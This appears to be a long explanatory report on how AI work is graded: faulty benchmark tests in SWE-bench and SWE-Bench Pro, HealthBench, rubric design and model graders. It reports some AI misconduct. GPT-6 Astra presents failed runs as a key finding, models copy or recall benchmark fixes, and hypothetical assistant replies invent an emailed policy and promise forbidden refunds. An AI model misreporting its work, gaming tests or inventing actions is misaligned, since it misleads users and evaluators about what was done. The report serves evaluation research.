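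The pilot used 18 issues from two projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's own researchers then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues, using a short rubric that listed five possible faults.

The tests rejected 11 of these submissions, all of which had faults in their core functionality. The other four passed, so only they are evidence of false acceptance. One of the four had faulty core functionality, while the other three worked. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

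Four submissions are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The two projects are also large and mature, with strict standards that many other projects don't have.

The March study fixed several of these weaknesses by using real maintainers, more issues and a human baseline. It also told the maintainers not to require new tests, whose absence was the one fault shared by all four passing submissions in the pilot. The gap remained, so missing tests can't fully explain it.

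### Tests that reject good patches

Wang and colleagues looked only at patches that had passed, but OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

They found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For instance, one issue in pylint, which checks Python code for errors, is a request for a diagram tool to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start.

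In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. One human patch in SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only the third. Models often fix that one and fail the tests for the other two.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model struggled with. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

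The result is harder to reconcile with METR's one issue in 27. Part of the explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether a patch that had actually failed was good enough to merge. An unfair test can reject a patch that no maintainer would want anyway. METR's sample was also small enough that it could have missed many cases.

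Unfair tests can favor models that have seen the answers. The benchmark's issues and fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model that didn't remember this could write an equally good patch and fail.

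#### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests, inspected files and studied why models had failed. The agents reviewed each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

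In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the human solution before seeing any of the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorts the problems into four groups, which lead to different errors:

| Fault | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the implementation that the task never mentions. | False rejection |
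| Underspecified prompt | The task leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce. | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | The task points toward behavior that the tests reject. | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch passes. | False acceptance |

The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. The true share may be higher than either figure, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, and a filter based on failed attempts is better suited to finding tests that reject good patches than tests that pass bad ones.

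The best models' scores on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks have one of the three faults that cause false rejections. If those tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing detail from the surrounding code, or remembered it.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which are records of past changes. Such a patch would pass the tests because it is correct, but the pass doesn't show that the model can solve the problem itself.

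The two kinds of error push scores in opposite directions, but they don't reliably cancel out. A model that loses points because strict tests reject its correct but unconventional code could end up with the same score as one whose incomplete code passes weak tests.

### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

Epoch AI found a similar problem outside pure programming. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one number, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model fully met the standard on any task.

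Each score is the share of rubric points a model earned. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the first round in October, reports that the leading models also scored 65% and warns that this score still means a failed task. Every submission would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had handed it in. A model can also earn most of its points on the easy items.

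In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra gave a plausible but wrong answer. It ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Code could have confirmed that the runs had failed and that the percentage was right, but the mistake was in the explanation.

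Epoch's comparison doesn't show that any benchmark graded an answer wrongly. The models did different work in the two cases, so the 17-point gap may reflect different skills as much as different grading. METR avoided this problem by having tests and maintainers judge the same patches. Epoch's set of tasks is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count 11 in the October round, so large differences on three or four could account for the whole gap.

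It does show that a tie on an index of benchmarks can hide a difference that matters to an employer. Cognition, a coding-agent company, has tried to measure what matters to employers with its FrontierCode benchmark, which tests whether a maintainer would merge the change.

### When the experts disagree

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Some of these rejections may reflect standards that changed after the original decision, and some probably reflect taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was over finishing touches.

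This makes any single rejection weak evidence that a patch was bad. The average acceptance rate is more informative because the human patches went through the same review. If the AI patches had been as good as the human ones, the maintainers would have accepted about 68% of those that passed the tests, but they accepted fewer than 40%. Inconsistent reviewing could explain that difference only if reviewers were harsher on AI patches, which the blinding was meant to prevent.

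We can't tell from the study how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn, but it randomly divided the patches between them. Having both review some of the same patches would have directly measured the noise in their judgments.

OpenAI's audits need a different kind of expert judgment. An engineer who calls a test unfair can point, for example, to a required function name that the task never mentions, and another engineer can check. Even so, the engineers and the AI-assisted review differed by 49 tasks, and where the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in only 74% of cases.

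The figure of 7.2% to 8.4% from Wang and colleagues depends least on opinion, since it comes from running existing tests. It relies on those tests being fair, and some may also reject work that doesn't follow one developer's approach. The figure is low because it leaves out every fault that the projects' developers hadn't thought to test.

Agreement may be lower still when experts compare whole pieces of work. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, professionals judge reports, presentations and other office work. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, these professionals agreed on which of two pieces was better only about 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The investment bankers who graded for Dücker and colleagues agreed far more often, but they were judging one written criterion at a time.

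## How is a rubric written so that a plausible wrong answer fails it?

Suppose the shop grades replies to the headphones question on whether they are clear, relevant, polite and complete. The refund answer meets all four criteria because it is easy to follow, deals with the return, is friendly and covers the label. A correct reply could score lower because some graders would find a refusal less polite.

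These criteria describe how an answer reads, so a plausible wrong answer can pass them. Adding "accurate" to the list helps only if the grader knows the return policy. A rubric written for this task can instead include the fact in a criterion, such as "States that the 14-day limit for opened items has passed." A grader who has never seen the policy can then still fail the refund answer.

### General and specific rubrics

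In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used 490 medical questions, each paired with a correct answer and a convincing false one. Three models of different ability graded both answers using a general rubric, a somewhat more specific one, and one made up mostly of expected facts. With the general rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. The differences between models shrank as the rubrics became more specific, because the grader needed to know less medicine.

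The researchers measured how often the rubrics scored the correct answer above the false one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. On the false answers that were hardest to spot, the most specific rubrics reached 0.792. Removing the criteria that check particular facts lowered this to 0.662 and raised the share of tied pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) also found that general criteria often produced ties because both the good and bad answers met them. For each medical question, model graders compared a physician's answer with a bad one, using five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by groups of questions, or criteria written for that question. The question-specific criteria picked out the physician's answer most reliably. The bad answers came from a model following rubrics for unrelated questions, so they were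 probably easier to spot than a false promise of a refund.

A question-specific rubric adds less when the grader already has the information from another source. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) had models grade students' Java programs with a general rubric and with question-specific ones, then compared the marks with those of human graders. On 150 solutions to algorithm problems, the correlation with human marks was 0.562 for the general rubric and 0.825 for the specific ones. On 80 answers to an object-oriented programming exam, it was 0.904 for the general rubric and 0.900 for the specific one.

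The models also saw a sample solution in each case. The exam led students through fixed steps, so their code resembled the sample, and the models could grade by comparing the two. The algorithm problems allow several approaches, so one sample is less useful. The human graders had used the same question-specific rubrics, which gave those rubrics an advantage in the comparison.

### Writing a criterion

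Each criterion should contain one requirement. The criterion "Politely explains that the 14-day limit has passed and that nothing is due" contains three. The reply "I'm sorry, but we never accept opened items" is polite and gives the right decision, but its reason is false. One grader might accept it for the decision, and another might reject it for the reason. If each requirement has its own criterion, the reply gets credit for its politeness and its decision but not for its reason.

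*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, calls rubrics "atomic" when they consist of minimal yes-or-no statements. Analytic rubrics score several broader dimensions, such as accuracy and style, and holistic rubrics give a single overall grade.

Yes-or-no criteria seem to give more consistent results than graded scales. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google researchers replaced rating scales for health advice with larger sets of yes-or-no questions, after which raters agreed with each other more. The researchers also had a model answer health questions for 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, once with their health data and once without the key measurements. An automated grader using yes-or-no questions consistently gave lower scores to the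 answers written without those measurements. With rating scales, the drop was smaller and inconsistent.

The yes-or-no rubrics also contained many more questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the format. A scale can still suit a quality that comes in degrees, such as how easy an explanation is to follow, especially if the rubric describes each level.

A criterion also needs to include enough information for the grader to judge it without guessing. To apply "Follows the return policy correctly", a grader needs the policy and the purchase date, and has to calculate whether the deadline has passed. The criterion "States that the 14-day limit for opened items has passed" already includes the result. But it becomes wrong if someone changes the purchase date in the task without updating the rubric.

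Specific criteria can be too narrow, like the unit tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. One of Pathak and colleagues' problems is to check whether two words are anagrams. The rubric lists three solutions, each worth four marks. Two involve counting letters, and the third sorts the letters of both words and compares the results. If the rubric had listed only the letter-counting steps, a correct program that sorts the letters would have failed.

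### Weights, penalties and blocking criteria

The table applies a weighted rubric to three replies to the headphones question. The first is the refund answer. The second is correct and courteous but doesn't cite the clause on opened items. The third reads "I'm sorry, but under our opened-item clause the 14-day limit has passed, so no refund or credit is due. As a gesture of goodwill, though, I'll refund you in full."

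| Criterion | Points | Refund answer | Correct answer without the clause | Goodwill refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the 14-day limit for opened items has passed | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says no refund or credit is due | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cites the opened-item clause | +2 | No | No | Yes |
| Is courteous | +1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promises a refund the policy forbids | −8 | Yes | No | Yes |
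| **Score** | | **−7/11** | **9/11** | **3/11** |

The score is

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

The positive points add up to 11. The refund answer gains one point for courtesy and loses eight for the promise, so it scores −7/11, or about −64%. The correct answer scores 9/11, or 82%.

The weights reflect what matters to the shop. Here the reason counts for more than the decision, because a false reason can mislead the customer about her next purchase. The answer "I'm sorry, but we never accept opened items" therefore gets only 4/11.

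Without the penalty, the refund answer would still score only 1/11. The penalty matters more for the goodwill reply, which would otherwise get full marks. A negative criterion like this one has to describe the harmful act, because "Does not promise a refund (−8)" would deduct points from every good answer.

Even with the penalty, the goodwill reply scores 27%, which looks like partial credit. If the shop considers any forbidden refund unacceptable, it can make that criterion blocking, so that an answer promising one fails outright. Blocking criteria should be few and easy to judge, because a grader that sees a promise where there is none will fail the whole answer.

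### HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, is the best-known example of this kind of scoring. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published it in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

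Dhole and Agichtein reproduce one conversation with its rubric. A woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Nine positive criteria, including arranging transport to an emergency facility and naming serious warning signs, are worth 75 points in total. Five negative criteria subtract ten points each. One penalizes advice to pull strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck. Another penalizes suggesting techniques that a woman in labor could never perform on herself, a plausible error because trained staff do use them.

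HealthBench uses the same formula as the headphones table. An answer that met all nine positive criteria and also advised pulling on the head would score 65/75, or 87%. The ten-point penalty lowers the score by only 13 percentage points, while the eight-point penalty in the headphones rubric lowers it by 73. A long rubric therefore needs larger penalties to make one dangerous error fail an answer, or a blocking criterion, which HealthBench's formula does not have.

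A single answer can score below zero. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for UK AISI's Inspect software, explains that the final average is clipped to between 0 and 1, but the individual scores are not. If an assistant scores −7/11 on the headphones task and 100% on another, its average is 18%. Clipping each score first would count the headphones answer as zero and raise the average to 50%.

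A high score also requires a thorough answer, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. A short answer can be correct and still miss most of the points, which may help explain why physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 13%.

#### Comparing the grader with physicians

OpenAI compared its model grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. For each verdict, "met" or "unmet", F1 combines the share of the grader's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the two scores. The average matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right about 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about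 0.44.

Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the model grader agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. The comparison did not cover the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, and the grader could be better or worse on those.

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts to find out why they differed. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. This supports giving graders more information, but the missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between the criteria explained 4% to 7%, so rewriting the criteria would probably leave most of the disagreement.

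#### Where HealthBench stands now

OpenAI has since released two related benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and AI models. Three or more physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented a benchmark for mental health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

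Researchers, including some who study rubrics, still use the original benchmark, but its scores are comparable only if the grading setup is the same. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% in the original paper and 61% on a sample that Farrow and colleagues graded with the benchmark's configuration. In December 2025, Inspect Evals got 50.5% for o3 on a different sample of 250 conversations, with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the grader.

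### Eight ways a rubric can fail

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Snorkel AI, classifies the faults of rubrics. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections and revised their categories until they found no new kind of fault. The table shows the percentage of human-written rubrics and of model-written rubrics that had each fault.

| Group | Fault | What is wrong | Written by people | Written by models |
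|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Words such as "clear" have no definition or example. | 53% | 87% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements. | 26% | 60% |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | The grader lacks the facts or limits needed to check a claim. | 42% | 47% |
| Content | Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades the wrong thing or rejects valid alternatives. | 63% | 20% |
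| Content | Missing criteria | The rubric omits something the task requires. | 47% | 37% |
| Consequences | Hackable | An answer can get top marks without being good. | 0% | 13% |
| Consequences | Low signal | Good and bad answers get similar scores. | 21% | 40% |
| Consequences | Redundant criteria | The rubric counts the same quality more than once. | 26% | 23% |

Reliability faults make graders disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system has to calculate the totals of 30 invoices. The rubric awards ten points if the "totals are correct" but doesn't list the correct totals, so each grader has to redo the arithmetic or trust the answer.

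A rubric has a content fault when it measures something other than the task, as when a rubric for a haiku about winter requires five academic citations and a reference list.

The third group covers rubrics whose scores are of little use even if graders agree. One rubric for a recommendation awards five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages, so an AI system can get full marks by padding its lists. Qi and colleagues recommend "quality gates", which make points depend on substance. For example, a rubric for study tips could count a tip only if it differs from the others and includes a concrete example. The shop's general rubric also has this low-signal fault, because the refund answer and a correct refusal score about the same.

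The experts agreed on 87% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.64. They agreed least about whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid, because they differed on when a rubric becomes too strict.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing roughly ten criteria for each of 5,000 conversations takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried having models write them. In the RIFT table, models' rubrics were more often vague and people's were more often too rigid, which suggests a trade-off. But the samples were small, and the two kinds of rubric came from different collections, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks.

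Dhole and Agichtein used a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to write rubrics for HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. They matched criteria by similarity in wording and meaning. The model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. Some of the unmatched criteria may still have been sound. But for the woman in labor, the model mostly wrote general warnings about urgency and left out details such as working with the local staff while waiting for transport.

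That rubric also had a worse fault, which was that five of its ten criteria carried negative points but described good behavior, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" (−2). If a grader applied them literally, an ideal answer would score zero, gaining 17 points from the positive criteria and losing 17 for avoiding the five mistakes. An otherwise ideal answer that recommended treatments requiring equipment the health post lacks would score 3/17. Such a rubric is worse than none because it rewards mistakes. The same fault may help explain why a set of answers that averaged 36.6% with the physicians' rubrics averaged −3.5% with the model's.

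Dhole and Agichtein propose retrieval as a remedy. Before the model writes a rubric, software searches for similar questions that already have physician-written rubrics and adds 20 of them to the prompt as examples. The share of missed criteria fell from 56% to 41%. The rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.55.

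Retrieval also made the rubrics more repetitive, and it didn't completely eliminate the sign error. The new rubric for the woman in labor still deducted ten points from an answer that "avoids recommending unsafe or unproven interventions". The method also needs expert rubrics for similar questions, so a team working in a new field would have to write those first.

Models can write much more specific criteria when they have the facts. A model also wrote the most specific rubrics in Farrow and colleagues' test, but it had seen a passage containing the relevant medical knowledge. A shop could give a model the return policy and the order record, ask it to draft criteria, and have the returns manager correct them. Qi and colleagues recommend this division of labor, with a model providing broad coverage and an expert correcting and sharpening the result.

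An expert's review is especially useful because models can be consistent without being right. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o, write rubrics and then apply them. Most of the criteria resembled human ones, and each model usually applied its own fairly consistently. The scores were less reliable on factual tasks such as summarizing biomedical papers. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

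### Errors the authors didn't foresee

A rubric can have none of these faults and still miss an error that its author did not anticipate. Suppose the assistant meets all four positive criteria in the headphones rubric but adds "I've emailed you a copy of the policy" when it sent nothing. It still scores 11/11, because the rubric has no criterion about invented actions.

Farrow and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in HealthBench. They had o3 answer 500 of its questions, then had another model insert a single error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care.

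The most common result was that the original and altered answers got the same score. On the same measure as before, where 0.5 is guessing, HealthBench's rubrics reached only 0.599. HealthBench Professional's rubrics were close to 0.5, probably in part because they average only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in the HealthBench sample. In the paper's opening example, a dose 100 times too high does not noticeably change the score.

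The rubrics were better at catching errors that a rubric writer can anticipate, such as telling a patient with dangerous symptoms to wait. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they were least likely to catch, although the clinicians strongly agreed that these were serious. An answer can contain many numbers, and the rubric writer doesn't know which ones it will include or get wrong.

A broader criterion can cover some of these gaps. When the researchers added a criterion for each of the 13 types of error, graders caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. But they also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after their training data ended. The criterion named a type of error without giving the facts needed to recognize it, so graders again had to rely on their own knowledge.

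The researchers also tried checking each claim against search results. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both answers the same score, the check flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody verified how many of the flagged claims were real errors.

Rubric authors can find some gaps by reading real outputs before they settle on the criteria. Siro and colleagues cite research by Shankar and others, who found that people often work out their criteria only as they look at a model's outputs. Trying the rubric on deliberately bad answers can reveal more gaps.

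## How does a model grade an answer against a rubric?

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source program by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how a model usually grades an answer against a rubric. The program sends the model one request per criterion and reads a verdict from each response. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then calculates the score from the verdicts.

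### One criterion from start to finish

Take the penalty from the weighted headphones rubric, which deducts eight points if the reply promises a refund the policy forbids. The grader's prompt could read:

> Grade one reply from a shop's assistant against this criterion: "The reply promises a refund that the return policy forbids." Ignore everything else about the reply, including its tone. Rely on the return policy and order record below, even if other shops do things differently. First work out what this customer is owed, then decide whether the reply promises a refund beyond that. A reply that mentions a refund only to refuse it does not meet the criterion. Return JSON with the fields "owed", "quote" (the exact words that decide the verdict, or blank), "reason" (one sentence) and "verdict" (MET, UNMET or CANNOT_TELL). Use CANNOT_TELL only if the policy or the order record is missing or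 does not cover the case. The policy, the order record, the customer's question and the reply follow.

For the refund answer, a good grader would write that the customer is owed nothing, quote "you'll get a full refund" and return MET. MET counts against the answer here because the criterion describes a fault. Autorubric's default prompt addresses this possible confusion by instructing the grader to decide whether the described trait is present, regardless of whether it is good or bad.

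Other criteria need other material, such as the email log for claims about actions. For courtesy, the reply is enough.

The order of the fields can matter because a model writes one token at a time, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The prompt above therefore puts the reason first, while Autorubric's default format puts the verdict first. Order matters less for models that reason before answering, but Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence that reasoning improves grading as mixed. They also warn that a model may make up its explanation afterwards to justify the verdict.

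The code adds up the points with the same formula as before, except that Autorubric raises any negative score to zero.

### What the grader can't judge without the policy

If the grader's prompt left out the return policy, the grader could check only whether the reply sounds right. The reply mentions a 30-day window and a day that falls inside it, which would sound right even if the shop's policy were different, because many shops accept returns within 30 days.

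The text the grader sees also matters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students that searches a collection of documents and answers from the passages it finds. GPT-5.4 saw the same passages as the assistant and graded its answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score for whether the answers stuck to the passages was close to the human raters' (1.67 against 1.63). Its average for correctness was higher than theirs (1.44 against 1.24), and it agreed only slightly with them on the correctness of individual answers (a kappa of 0.14).

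In the headphones example, if the shop's assistant had found only the rule for unopened items, its refund promise would match that passage and still be wrong. A grader would need the whole policy to catch the error.

A reference answer can supply the facts instead. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), showing 11 open-source graders a reference answer raised their average agreement with each other from 76.6% to 81.4%. Voting over five references improved accuracy by less than a percentage point compared with using one.

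The grader also has to look for the reference's facts in the answer, because checking only the answer's claims against the reference can miss omissions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested answers that gave only the first half of the facts in a reference. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference, it recognized 16% of these answers as incomplete, because every claim in them was true. When it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, it recognized 87%. The test favored the second method, because Zhang made the answers incomplete by removing the kind of content that method looks for.

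A rubric of expected facts already works in the second direction, so it would catch a reply that rules out a refund but omits store credit. But it misses false additions, such as the invented email. Zhang found that for common misconceptions, which contradict the reference, checking the answer claim by claim was at least as accurate as grading it whole.

### Safeguards and the faults they target

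**Separate calls.** A grader that sees the whole rubric at once may let one quality affect its view of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, the refund answer's friendliness could make its facts seem more reliable. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) adds that only a strong grader can reliably combine many qualities into one number.

Separate calls cost more, though the cost rises less than the number of requests does. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods in a later study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), using graders current in the autumn of 2026. Grading the whole rubric in one call cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

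Grading each criterion in a separate call can also deprive the grader of information it needs. *Autorubric* reports results on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to college chemistry questions. One question has a two-point criterion for fully explaining a relationship and a one-point criterion for partially explaining it. On the one-point criterion, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grader in only 5 of 32 cases, because it tended to award the point when the human had not. The human graders probably gave that point only to students who had not fully explained the relationship. A grader that sees only the one-point criterion doesn't have this rule, so it may award the point for a full explanation too.

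A grader that lacks the policy has to guess unless it has a **"cannot tell" option**. The code then needs a rule for scoring unanswered criteria. Autorubric skips them by default, but it can also give them zero, give partial credit or count them as failures. Skipping can be dangerous for penalties. If the grader can't tell whether the policy forbids the goodwill refund in the headphones table, skipping the penalty raises that reply's score from 3/11 to 11/11.

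Examples labeled with correct verdicts show the grader how strictly to read a criterion. Autorubric balances them between met and unmet, because a grader given four passes and one failure might pass too many answers. On RiceChem, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became right and 32 right ones became wrong. A much smaller model trained on the RiceChem data by other researchers reached 86.8%.

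Some graders favor an option because of its position in the list. For criteria with several levels, Autorubric therefore shuffles the options and gives each one a fixed value, so "very clear" is worth the same wherever it appears. The order in which a grader reads the answer and the reference can also affect the score, so the metric in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) averages the scores from both orders.

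**Quoted evidence.** A grader can claim that a reply contains something it doesn't. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a grading method that makes this error easier to catch. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist, which the software reuses unchanged for every text. The software then numbers the sentences of the text, and the grader marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present. If a short passage can settle an item, the grader must copy it word for word and give the sentence number, and code checks that the words are there.

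In one example, a student argues that people should join a program that shipped livestock and aid overseas after the Second World War. One checklist item is whether the essay uses relevant evidence from its source, and the grader cites sentence 14, "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." The code finds the quote and accepts it.

A real quote can still be poor evidence. A careless grader could cite "You're still inside our 30-day return window" from the refund answer as proof that the reply follows the policy. A grader also can't quote something that is missing from the answer. When the researchers removed the evidence step, agreement with human scores fell on all four of their datasets, but by amounts that chance could explain. The clearest benefit of quoting evidence is that a person can check a verdict quickly.

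Several graders can judge the same answer and take a majority vote, which is meant to remove occasional mistakes. If three graders each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders share many of their mistakes. They compared 84 confident errors by Jev, a fast classifier designed for this kind of judgment, with the verdicts of the three language models named above. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Human raters had disagreed about most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. Still, a jury that took the graders' median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader.

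The voting rule also affects the error rates. For the refund penalty, the shop could fail a reply if any one grader finds a forbidden promise, which would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

#### Which safeguards help?

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three graders with several of these safeguards on and off, using 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The first row of the table shows how often each grader chose the reference label with Autorubric's standard setup for this test, which included shuffling and three labeled examples. The other rows show the change in percentage points.

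| Setup | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| No labeled examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| No shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Repeated votes by the same model | at most +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Several safeguards removed | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

No safeguard helped all three graders. A joint vote by the three models reached 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. A model also wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. But the differences between graders are far larger than the effect of any safeguard.

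The choice of grader also affects a system's score. Under the same rubrics, reports by OpenAI's Deep Research agent averaged 62% when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% when graded by Gemini 3 Flash.

### RAND's case for simple graders

In April 2026, the research organization RAND published a comparison of five grader designs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested them on four sets of work that experts had already scored:

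- 235 argumentative essays by school students
- 48 answers to specialist biology questions
- records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier
- 596 responses to harmful requests, scored by how far the model complied

The simplest design, the single rubric, puts the instructions, the scoring scale and the answer into one prompt and asks for one score. In the second, a model makes the rubric more detailed before grading. The third checks one required item at a time and adds up the results. In the fourth, a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. In the last, a program called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce the grader's errors on practice examples.

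The table shows results for GPT-4.1, the most capable of the five models tested. All five are now old. Each figure is the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. An error of 12% on the essays' six-point scale is a bit more than half a point.

| Design | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
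| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| One item at a time | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| Revised prompt (DSPy) | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

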